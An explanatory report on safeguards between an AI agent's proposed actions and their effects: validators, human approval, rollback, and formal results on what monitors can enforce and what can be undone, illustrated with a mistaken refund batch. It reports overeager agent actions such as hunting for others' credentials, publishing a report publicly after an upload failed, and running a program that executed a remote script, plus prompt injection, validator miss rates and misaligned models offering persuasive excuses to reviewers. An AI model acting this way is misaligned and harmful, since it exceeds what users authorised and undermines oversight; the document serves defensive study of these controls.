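# Validation, human review and rollback for AI systems that execute actions

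## What happens between an agent's decision and its effect

An AI agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that pursues a task by choosing and executing actions over several steps. Agents now edit code, change databases, answer customers and move money, and their mistakes include deleted tables, payments to the wrong person and unintended emails. Developers therefore place controls between an agent's proposal of an action and the action's lasting effect. The usual controls are automatic validation, approval by a person, and ways to undo the action.

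### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it depends on other software to delete a file or pay a customer. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a structured request, known as a tool call, the developer's program carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A tool call names one of the tools the developer has made available, such as a shell command, a database query or a payment, and supplies the details, for example that customer 1182 should be refunded 30 pounds.

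OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the company's coding agent works. Each query to the model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, appends the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. A question about which files are in a folder may take two or three turns. Restructuring a program's login code and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls, according to Anthropic's *Agent loop*.

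Ordinary software always runs between an agent's decision and its effect, however short the gap. Anthropic lets developers attach hooks there, which are pieces of code that can intercept, modify or block a tool call before it runs. Each tool call's result also becomes part of the input to the next decision, so a misleading file that the agent opens on its third step can still affect a payment on its twentieth.

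### Four stages and three output controls

A control can act at any of four stages in this loop. An input control acts on what reaches the agent, for example by screening a web page for planted instructions. A process control restricts the agent's plan, memory, data flows and permissions. An output control acts on a proposed action before its effect becomes final. A post-impact control monitors, repairs or compensates for effects after they reach the outside world.

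Validation is the output control that needs no person. A validator uses fixed rules or a model to allow or block a proposed action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its "auto mode", where a second model judges tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The validator denied the call and prompted the user for instructions.

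AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that developers sort an agent's proposed actions by impact and reversibility to decide how much human review each one gets. Low-risk, reversible actions run unattended, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The request sent to the reviewer should include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the history of the run. An automatic filter first removes clear policy violations, so that people review the ambiguous cases.

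In prepared rollback, the system sets up a way to undo an action before taking it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that Claude Code saves a copy of the affected files before changing them, so the user can restore the earlier versions.

These controls can substitute for each other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a design in which edits inside the user's project folder skip the validator, partly because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control, which records successive changes to the code. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the validator unless a narrower rule already allows them.

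A check also has to return its result in time to stop the action; otherwise it is not an output control. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a test of agents in shared professional workspaces, includes a task in which the user told Claude Opus 5 to run a compiled program for a comparison of electric-vehicle prices. The agent ran the program and, in the same message, asked for a readable version of its code to verify it. Both results came back together. By then the program had downloaded and executed a remote script, so the agent's warning came too late. In a related case, GPT-6 Astra tried to read the file, failed, and ran it anyway.

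### Other ways of dividing the same ground

Authors divide the loop differently, mostly according to what they want to build or count. Some follow the agent's own workflow. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses five recurring steps (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn), with checks before and after each act. Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026), in *S^3*, separate input, memory, planning, tool selection, tool execution and tool observation, because each step exposes different information. For example, a poisoned memory is visible when the agent retrieves it, while an instruction planted in a tool's response is visible only when that response arrives. They use "output" to mean the agent's final answer to the user, whereas in the four-stage scheme it means the action.

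*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes the finest of these divisions, listing seven points at which a supervising system can intervene. Plan formation and tool selection fall under process control. Context retrieval and the return of a tool's response fall under input control, the latter because the agent reads the response next. The choice of the call's arguments and the "action commit", when the call crosses the system's boundary, fall under output control. The last point, the sealing of the audit record, supports later investigation. Tallam observes that existing systems most often intervene at the commit because it coincides with the tool call, although a check there has the least information about what the agent was trying to achieve. A check on the plan has the broadest view, but most current software offers the fewest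 places to attach one.

*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) sorts public incidents with coding agents by the stage at which a boundary the user relied on stopped holding: instruction, permission, interface, executor, saved state or recovery. Much of this describes the output stage in more detail. In one permission failure, the software listed the user's deny rules but never checked them. In one executor failure, a command to move files failed and fell back on a command that deletes them. A validator or human reviewer checking the proposed move would have found nothing wrong with it.

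*Faramesh* (2026) and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, both classify safeguards by when they act. *Faramesh* separates filters on what the model generates, authorization at the moment of execution, and logging afterwards. It argues that nothing else can refuse a proposal that gets past the filters, since logging cannot refuse anything. The survey sorts research by whether the main contribution acts before, during or after the action, and found only one paper proposing a mechanism that acts afterwards. Such a mechanism cannot prevent the action, but once the earlier gate has let the action through, it is the only way to catch an authorization that had gone stale by the time the agent used it.

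Auditors and security engineers classified controls long before AI agents existed. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's rules for federal agencies, distinguishes preventive from detective controls mainly by timing. A preventive control is meant to avoid an unintended event, while a detective control is meant to discover one after it occurs, soon enough to correct it. Many schemes make correction a separate category. ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of 93 security controls, labels each one as preventive, detective, corrective or a mixture of these, according to ISO27001security, a website about the standards.

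The older scheme sorts controls by their position relative to the harmful event, while the four stages sort them by their position in the agent's workflow, so the categories do not match one to one. Input, process and output controls are all largely preventive, so the label "preventive" does not help a developer choose among them. A validator fits two of the older labels, because it prevents a bad effect by detecting a bad proposal. The older labels are more useful after the event, because they separate discovery from repair, which the four-stage scheme groups together.

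Writers who apply the old labels to agents disagree about which controls belong under each label. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sorts controls into five types and puts human approval under containment, with sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent's commands can reach). It puts rollback of compromised software under correction, and logs and the revocation of credentials under recovery. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses prevention, assurance and recovery, and lists controls on data leakage under both prevention and recovery.

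### Where rollback belongs

Rollback means restoring the state that existed before an action. It causes problems in all of these schemes because the word refers to two tasks that happen at different times.

First, someone has to make it possible to stop or undo the action by saving the prior state, staging the action, or delaying the commit. Staging means holding the action's effects in a copy or a queue until a person or a program accepts them. The commit is the moment at which an effect becomes final or visible to others. These steps belong to the output stage because they happen before the effect is final. In Tallam's architecture, the commit is the last point at which the system can stop an action without compensation, and a rollback from there requires a checkpoint that the system saved beforehand. If an agent overwrites the only copy of a file, for example, the system can't restore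 the earlier version.

Repair is the other job. Once outsiders have seen or used the effect, any remedy is a post-impact control, and it usually takes the form of compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one without restoring the exact prior state. Tallam uses "rollback" for both restoring and compensating, and acknowledges that some effects admit neither, since nobody can unsend an email. The architecture therefore demands explicit authorization for actions of that sort. (Computer scientists have worked out the kinds of reversibility formally.)

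The dividing line depends more on exposure than on whether the command has run. A programmer who reverts an agent's edits before sharing them is still at the output stage, even though the edits are on the disk. Xiao and colleagues draw a similar line in their recovery module. If a tool's response contains a planted instruction, the module removes the instruction before the agent reads the response, and the task continues. But if a household robot has already spilled a plant's water over an electrical appliance, the system has to switch the appliance off and mop up.

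### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose an online shop has charged 40 customers twice for a 30-pound order. An employee asks an agent to refund the extra charges, which should cost 1,200 pounds. The agent writes a database query to find the customers, but the query selects everyone who made two payments that month instead of everyone who paid twice for the same order. It returns 400 people, including the 40 who were overcharged. The agent prepares 12,000 pounds in refunds, 10,800 of it for people the shop owes nothing, and drafts an email to each of the 400 apologising for the double charge.

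An input control would most likely find nothing, because the employee's request is genuine, the payment records are accurate, and neither contains a planted instruction.

A check on the plan would probably pass it too, because "Find the affected customers, refund them, tell them" is a sensible plan and the fault is in a condition of the query. Permissions are more likely to help. If the shop had allowed the agent to spend at most 1,500 pounds on this task, the batch would fail whatever the reason for its size. A ceiling of 100 pounds per refund would not stop it, because each of the 400 payments is only 30 pounds. This is a cumulative violation, a breach made up of steps that each look permitted on their own, and it shows a limit that checking has even in principle.

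At the output stage, the error finally shows up as a number, 400 refunds instead of 40. A validator that compares the batch with the request would stop it, provided the validator has both figures, which it may not. The validator in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls. Anthropic chose this design so that hostile text in a web page or file cannot reach the validator, but acknowledges that the validator therefore cannot always tell where the agent got a particular target. If the refund call said only "pay everyone on list 7", a validator built that way would have no count to compare with the request.

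A human reviewer can catch a mistake more easily when the request states what the action will do. If it reads "refund 400 customers, total 12,000 pounds; the instruction mentioned 40", the discrepancy is easy to see. If it reads "run refund_batch.py", the reviewer has to open the script and find the bad condition. An approval can also become outdated. If the reviewer approves a list of 40 customers and the script repeats the query when it issues the refunds, the money goes to the customers on the new list.

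Preparation for rollback would help more the longer it delays an action's effects. If the shop holds refunds in a queue until evening and holds the emails until the refunds clear, an employee who notices the mistake at four o'clock can cancel them all before any money or email goes out. Without the queue, the emails are final within seconds, possibly before the payments are. A saved copy of the shop's database offers weaker protection, because restoring it would erase the shop's record of the refunds while the money stayed in 400 bank accounts.

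Post-impact controls apply after an action has taken effect. Monitoring might flag a day on which refunds ran at ten times the expected total. The shop can then ask 360 people to return 30 pounds each, or write off the 10,800 pounds. GAO describes the same choice for government payments. Agencies can match data, validate it and obtain supervisory approval before paying, or review payments afterwards and try to recover the excess. GAO tells managers to consider preventive checks first because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and warns that slow correction limits the value of detective controls.

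### Misses and false blocks

Every check on a proposed action, whether by software or a human reviewer, has two error rates. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through. The false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Judging a check requires both rates, because a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless.

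Anthropic's March 2026 figures for auto mode show a tradeoff between false blocks and missed overeager actions. A quick first filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions. Adding a slower second check of flagged calls cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The overeager set held only 52 actions, so each one moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.

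The effect of this tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 20 of 10,000 proposed actions were dangerous, then at the rates above, the first filter alone would stop about 850 harmless actions and let one or two dangerous ones through. The full system would stop about 40 harmless actions and let three or four dangerous ones through, so most of its blocks would still be false alarms. That is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually needs only one retry to find another route after a false block, and the system calls in the user only after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. The shop might choose differently because a false block delays some refunds by an hour, while a miss costs 10,800 pounds.

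Miss rates from different test sets cannot be compared directly. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode's miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7% after work with Apollo Research, a safety startup that injected attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The attacks were synthetic and designed to find the validator's weak spots, and Anthropic cautions against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

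### Four sources of dangerous actions

In the same March account, Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, taking an action that helps with the task but goes beyond what the user authorized, such as searching configuration files for other people's credentials after a login error. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An attacker may redirect it by planting instructions in content it reads, which is called prompt injection. Finally, the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see misalignment of this kind in practice, though it tests every model for it.

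The shop's faulty filter is an honest mistake. Sending the emails would also be overeager if nobody had asked for them. The same batch of 400 refunds could also result from a customer's complaint containing text that tells the agent to refund everybody, which the input control could have detected. A model whose own goals favored overpaying could also submit the batch and describe it to the reviewer as routine.

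Anthropic argues that the remedy in all four cases is to block the action. That is right for the money, since 12,000 pounds leaves the account whatever the cause. But the causes leave different traces, which affects which stage catches which fault. An injection leaves hostile text in something the agent has read. A misaligned model may supply a persuasive excuse, which is one reason auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the validator. Overeager actions leave little except a mismatch with what the user wanted, and Anthropic found its validator weakest at detecting this mismatch. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the validator had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, the validator accepted this as permission to overwrite the shared history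 of the code.

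## Formal results on what a check before execution can enforce

Better judgment would prevent some validator failures, such as when Claude Code's validator read too much into "clean up the PR". But some policies can't be enforced by any mechanism that only looks at the next action and allows or refuses it, however good its judgment. Computer scientists identified these policies while studying operating systems and downloaded programs. Their results also apply to agents, because tool calls are a sequence of actions that other software can intercept.

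### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, identifies a malicious user with legitimate access as the main threat, because a barrier around the machine does not stop someone already inside. It recommends a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

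The monitor must meet three requirements. The system must always invoke it, because any code exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch it off. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but this check lapsed whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because nobody could completely test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

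The coding agent that listed its user's deny rules and never checked them broke the requirement of constant invocation. For agents, it is harder to keep the validator small enough to test completely. A programmer can exhaustively check the few lines of code that enforce a spending cap, but nobody can do that for a language model with billions of parameters. Developers can still build the software that routes every call to such a model as a reference monitor, but this assures only that every call is checked, not that the model's verdicts are correct. Attacking the model to test it doesn't provide that assurance either, because a failed attack leaves a system's security unknown, as Anderson noted of the "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems.

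### Safety, liveness and the security automaton

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analyzed what a monitor that meets all three requirements can enforce. In his model, the monitor sees each step of a run just before it happens and can halt the run, but it has no information about future steps or about other runs the program might have produced. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

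A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. If a run violates the property, it does so within a finite number of steps, after which no continuation can satisfy it. "No refund exceeds 50 pounds" is a safety property, because nothing that happens after a 60-pound refund can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, which means that every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every affected customer is eventually refunded" is a liveness property.

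The proof relies on the monitor having no information about the program's future steps. Suppose a partial run is unacceptable but would become acceptable if the program took one more step. Halting the program cuts off a run that might have become acceptable, but if the monitor waits, the program may stop on its own and leave the run unacceptable. A halting monitor avoids this problem only when no unacceptable partial run can later become acceptable, which the definition of safety guarantees.

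Schneider specified enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols (the steps the program might attempt) and a rule that gives the next state, if any, for each state and symbol. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. If the rule gives a next state for the step the program is about to take, the step goes ahead. Otherwise the monitor halts the program.

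One of Schneider's example policies forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton starts in a state that permits every action. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which permits everything except sending. Several monitors can run together to enforce all of their policies, so a developer can add a spending cap without rewriting the rule about files.

### The refund batch under two caps

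In the shop's case, the agent has prepared 400 refunds of 30 pounds each, and only 40 of the customers are owed anything. An automaton with a single state and no memory can enforce a cap of 50 pounds per refund, but it would pass all 400 refunds.

A cumulative cap of 2,000 pounds needs a memory of what the agent has already paid:

```
State: s, the total refunded so far; at the start s = 0
refund(v), if s + v ≤ 2000   →  allow; s becomes s + v
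any other kind of action     →  allow; s stays the same
```

After 66 refunds, s is 1,980. The 67th would raise it to 2,010, and the automaton has no transition for that, so the monitor stops the run. The shop owes money to only 40 people, so at least 26 of the 66 payments already made, or 780 pounds, were wrong. That minimum assumes all 40 overcharged customers are among the first 66 on the list. In a random order, about 59 of the 66 payments would be wrong, at a cost of nearly 1,800 pounds.

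In general, a cap of C pounds on total refunds allows C/r refunds of r pounds each, rounded down. If k customers are owed a refund, at least that number minus k are mistakes. Lowering the cap to 1,200 pounds, the exact sum the shop owes, reduces that minimum to zero, but all 40 payments could still go to the wrong people because the cap limits the total without checking who is paid.

If the shop stages the refunds and submits them as one action, the same automaton receives a single request for 12,000 pounds and refuses it before anyone is paid. The policy is the same, but the step is larger. Schneider's theory allows a step to be a single memory access or a high-level operation, and here the choice of step determines whether 66 payments go out or none.

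*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to agents that use tools. One of its example policies caps the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. That rule would not help the shop, because each recipient gets only 30 pounds, well below any sensible cap. The shop needs one counter across all recipients, which Ray's framework also allows.

Unlike Schneider's monitor, Ray's gate refuses a single action and lets the agent carry on. Its limits are nearly the same, since it still enforces only safety properties, and only those whose acceptable partial runs its rule language can recognize. But the agent can try again. After refusing the 67th refund, for example, the gate would still allow a refund of 20 pounds.

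### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can suppress an action or insert one of their own, besides halting or refusing. They call a monitor sound if everything outsiders can observe obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of runs that already obeyed the policy. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor could enforce any policy by blocking everything.

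The extra powers add nothing if the monitor must pass each acceptable action before the program moves on to the next and the program may perform its actions in any order. Such a monitor can still enforce all safety properties and no others. If it corrects a partial run that is bad so far, it changes the run, so it can no longer pass the run through unchanged if later steps would have made it valid.

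An edit automaton gains enforcement power by delaying actions. In the 2003 paper's example, a customer at a market must pay for any apples taken, either before or after taking them. When the customer takes apples first, the monitor holds that action back. If the matching payment comes next, the monitor releases both actions together; otherwise, it issues a warning and abandons the transaction. With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce any property that a computer can check on a finished run, provided every run ends.

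For programs that may run forever, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), found that a monitor can enforce a narrower but still large class of properties, called "renewal" properties. Under such a property, a valid endless run repeatedly reaches points where everything so far is valid, and the monitor can then release the actions it has held back. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. It excludes the rule that a program using several files must eventually close each one it opens, because the program can obey this rule and still have at least one file open at every moment, so the monitor never reaches a point where release is safe.

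The queue that holds the shop's refunds until evening uses this principle. It works only if the agent can continue as though the payments had gone through. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where this is impossible, because a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Refunds would have the same problem if the agent needed the bank's confirmation number for its next step.

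### Why blocking cannot get the customers paid

Blocking can stop an agent from issuing a wrong refund but cannot make it issue the correct one. In Schneider's commercial example, an automaton can stop a seller from doing anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that, in present systems, blocking unsafe actions does not in itself ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

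A rule with a deadline, such as "Every affected customer is refunded within seven days", is a safety property because a breach occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the agent, because time keeps passing after the agent stops. Schneider used a rule of this kind to show that some safety properties also cannot be enforced this way. Halting would work if the limit were a number of program steps instead of a length of time.

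A queue comes closer because it can hold refunds until all 40 are present and then release them together, so that either everyone is paid or nobody is. If the agent stalls after 39, nobody is paid. To finish the job, the monitor would have to do the agent's work by inserting the missing refund itself, which requires knowing who is owed money and having the authority to pay.

### Policies about more than one run

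The promise to refund everyone is a statement about one run, so an auditor with the complete record could say whether the shop kept it. Some policies on information can't be checked from the record of one run. Suppose the agent can see which customers the shop suspects of fraud, and it writes to one of the suspects, "Your refund will take five days." That sentence reveals the suspicion if only suspects get it, but not if everyone does. The record of the run is the same in both cases, and the difference is what the agent would have written if the customer had not been a suspect.

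*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave such policies a general form. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if every run of the system is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. The paper's main example is noninterference, which requires that removing the commands of users with high clearance changes nothing that users with low clearance can observe. Statistical targets can also be hyperproperties. For example, a limit on the average response time across all runs is a hyperproperty because it depends on the runs together, whereas a limit on the average within each run is an ordinary property.

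Blocking can make a system that satisfies one of these policies violate it. This can't happen with a safety property, because blocking only removes runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. Blocking the runs in which it chose a fixed 0 or 1 leaves only runs that output the secret, which violates the policy.

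What a monitor can do is enforce a stricter rule that implies the policy, and Schneider's ban on sending after a file read is one. The price is false blocks, since most messages sent after reading a file leak nothing. (Some agent designs instead track where each piece of data came from.)

### Scripts whose effects nobody can predict

These results all assume that the monitor knows what the next action is. When the agent proposes "run refund_batch.py", the action is whatever the script does, and no general method can work that out from the script's code. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out such a method for every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

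No checker can always tell whether running a script would delete the customer table. For any program that only calculates, someone could write a script that runs the program and then deletes the table. This script deletes the table if and only if the program finishes, so a checker that was always right about the deletion could also decide, for every such program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

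The proof does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but they have too many possible cases to search in practice. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every script, though many individual scripts are easy to check, such as a one-line command that deletes a named file. A checker that must always answer will pass some harmful scripts or block some harmless ones. A cautious developer can choose to block some harmless scripts by refusing any that the checker cannot show to be harmless.

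Monitoring the script as it runs avoids having to predict what it will do. Ligatti and colleagues cite a result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that monitors with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more than analysis of the text alone. A monitor at the shop's payment system can wait until refund_batch.py requests a refund. But it then processes the refunds one at a time, so the problem of the 66 payments returns. Running the script first in a copy of the system would reveal the whole batch.

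The rules themselves can be just as hard to analyze. A developer may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a set that cannot is presumably a mistake. Ray proved that no program can answer this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, because two such counters can simulate any computer. The question can be answered for spending caps, because their counters only rise and every total above the cap can be treated alike, which leaves a finite number of cases.

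### What the theorems assume

The largest assumption is that someone has written the right policy. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that made agents conform to formal rules 100% of the time in retail and airline tasks. One rule says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. All 400 of the shop's refunds could satisfy this rule, since each would go back to the card used for the purchase. Translating a rule into formal terms can also introduce errors. The condition printed in the paper accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is.

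The words in a policy also have to match the system. Schneider pointed out that the ban on sending works only if "send" covers every way a message can leave, including ones deep in the software. For example, an agent without access to the email tool may still be able to post text to a website from the command line.

A monitor also needs a trustworthy record of what has happened. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a formal monitor with five general rules, such as one requiring approval before any destructive action. On AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. The fault was in the recordings rather than the logic. Because the recordings contained no approvals, a rule against unapproved deletions flagged every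 deletion.

Some rules depend on a judgment that no exact test can make, such as whether an email contains personal data. For these rules, Ray replaces the guarantee with a frontier, which gives the lowest false-block rate possible at each miss rate for the information a check receives. Small miss rates add up over a long task. If an agent attempts ten violations and the check misses each one independently with a probability of 5%, at least one gets through about 40% of the time. Ray also describes a calibration method that keeps the risk below a chosen limit, but it may do so by blocking everything, as it did for all 23 model judges in Ray's test when the limit was 5%.

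Developers cannot derive a particular validator's error rates from theory, and even measured error rates do not determine how well the validator will work in use. Ray constructs two systems in which the agents behave the same way without a gate and the judge has the same error rates. When the gate blocks an action, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Developers must run an agent with the gate in place to find out which kind it is.

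## Formal results on what can be undone

Any check that sometimes misses errors will eventually pass a wrong action, and the damage then depends on whether anyone can undo it. Database researchers have studied how to undo actions for decades. In their results, whether an action can be undone depends largely on who has seen its effect before the system tries to remove it.

### Transactions

A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect or all have no effect. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where a deal binds every party or none. A transaction that succeeds commits, after which its effects survive any crash, while one that fails aborts and leaves no effects. For example, if a bank's computer crashes during a transfer, after subtracting 30 pounds from a shop's account but before adding it to a customer's, the database restores the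 shop's balance.

To abort a transaction, a database uses a log that records the old and new values for each change. It works backwards through the log and restores the old values. Until the transaction commits, the database must also hide its changes from other transactions. If another transaction read one of these uncommitted values, acted on it and committed, the database could no longer undo everything that followed from the change. Most databases therefore lock a record while a transaction is changing it.

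Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. The database must defer a real action until the transaction commits, so it writes the action in the log and performs it only after everything else has succeeded.

Several databases can share a transaction through two-phase commit. A coordinator checks whether each participant is ready to commit. A participant that replies yes can no longer abort on its own. If all of them reply yes, the coordinator tells them to commit, and otherwise they all abort. This works only if every participant accepts the coordinator's authority, which an online shop can't expect of its bank and email provider.

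Gray's example of the difficulty is a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer. Each booking is a complete transaction for the airline or hotel, so the travel agent cannot abort it and can only ask for a cancellation. A trip can also stay open for weeks, whereas the transactions of 1981 lasted a second or two, and locks held for weeks would block everyone else. Gray also reports that deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other forever, appear to rise with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would multiply them by 16.

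### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of smaller transactions, T1 to Tn. Each step commits on its own, so it does not hold up other work while the rest of the task continues. If the saga fails partway, the system runs compensating transactions (C1, C2 and so on) to amend what it has already done. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, gave sagas a formal definition, which permits two histories when the steps run one after another:

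```
success:               T1 T2 ... Tn
failure after step k:  T1 T2 ... Tk Ck ... C2 C1     (1 ≤ k < n)
```

The last step has no compensation because its commit completes the saga. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a shop should cancel a delivery before deleting the order it belongs to.

A saga guarantees less than a transaction. Other people can see and use the result of each step before the saga finishes, so restoring the exact earlier state can be wrong. Suppose a customer has 50 pounds of store credit, an agent wrongly adds 30, and the customer then spends 20, which leaves 60. Restoring the saved value of 50 would give back the 20 pounds the customer spent. Subtracting 30 gives the right balance, 30 pounds. Gray described this technique of logging the size of a change instead of the old value, and noted that nobody knew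 how far it would generalize beyond addition and subtraction. Subtraction may still not recover all the shop's money. If the customer had spent 70 pounds, it would leave a balance of minus 20, which the shop would have to collect.

Somebody also has to supply the compensations. Gray suggested that each step, as it runs, should return the name and details of its own compensation for the log, and that a compensation of last resort might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". The formal definition of a saga requires an aborted saga to compensate for every committed step, so it does not allow for a compensation that permanently fails. Real payment services, however, do not guarantee that a compensation will eventually succeed.

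### The output commit problem

The same obstacle arises in rollback recovery, where programs save copies of their state, known as checkpoints, and restart from one after a crash. Programs that exchange messages cannot always restart independently. If a sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a point before the message arrived, or it would hold a message that nobody had sent. One restart can therefore force others, sometimes sending programs back to their initial state.

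When a system rolls back to an earlier state, the outside world does not roll back with it. A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed, as Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. Before releasing any output, a system must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem. The system can save a checkpoint before releasing the output, or it can log enough information to replay its work up to the moment of release. Either method may delay the output.

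Replay relies on the strong assumption that the program does exactly the same thing every time between unpredictable events, and that the log contains every such event. A language model's output can vary between runs on the same input, so each output counts as an unpredictable event. To replay an agent's run faithfully, the software has to save and reuse the model's original tool calls, because asking the model again may produce different ones. Elnozahy and colleagues similarly advise saving each message from outside the system before processing it, because the sender may be unable to send it again.

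Solving the output commit problem keeps a system's records consistent with what it has released, but it doesn't make the output correct. A shop with perfect recovery would know which 400 customers it had emailed but still could not recall the emails. Delaying output helps catch mistakes only if a person or a validator examines it before release.

### Agent state and world state

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of state for AI agents. Epistemic state is what the agent has in its context, including its beliefs and the information it has gathered. Software can always roll this back by cutting the context off at an earlier point. World state is what the agent's actions have changed outside the context, and software can roll back only part of it. Rolling back the epistemic state alone is risky, because an agent that no longer has the record of a payment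 may pay again.

Zhai and colleagues assign each action to one of four classes according to its effect on world state. The shop's actions illustrate them:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The action leaves world state as it was | Query the payment records |
| Exactly reversible | An inverse action restores the earlier state | Mark an order "refund pending" |
| Compensable | No inverse exists, but another action leads to an acceptable state | Refund a customer's card |
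| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Delete the only copy of a file |

The definition of an inverse is strict. An action *a* has an inverse *a*⁻¹ if performing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing:

```
exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id
```

Deleting a file is the inverse of creating it only if no file with that name existed before. If the agent overwrote an older file, deleting the new one does not restore the old one.

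Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to derive the cost of a user changing the instructions after the agent has acted. Undoing a conflicting action has no cost if the action changed nothing, and has the same cost as its inverse if the action is exactly reversible. A compensable action has a cost that no planner can avoid once the agent has acted. If a conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can no longer fully satisfy the new instructions. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result's reliability in practice depends on how accurately the actions are labelled.

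Those labels are open to dispute. Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead put external side effects in an irreversible tier. Both can be right, because whether an action is compensable depends on what the user would accept. A correction may repair an email that gave the wrong delivery date, but not one that disclosed a customer's address to another customer.

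Kang and colleagues use five tiers instead of four. One of the tiers they add is for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds, such as booking a hotel room that the guest can cancel free of charge until six o'clock. In their compensable tier, a loss such as a cancellation fee lowers the action's score. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step gives the whole sequence a score of 0. The order of the steps doesn't change the score, but it still matters to the shop because it determines what the agent has already done when something goes wrong.

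### Idempotence and retries

An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. "Set this order's status to refunded" is idempotent, while "add 30 pounds to this account" is not. Idempotence is different from reversibility: deleting a file twice is the same as deleting it once, and the file is still gone. (Zhai and colleagues use "Idempotent" as the name of their no-change class, which is narrower than the usual meaning.)

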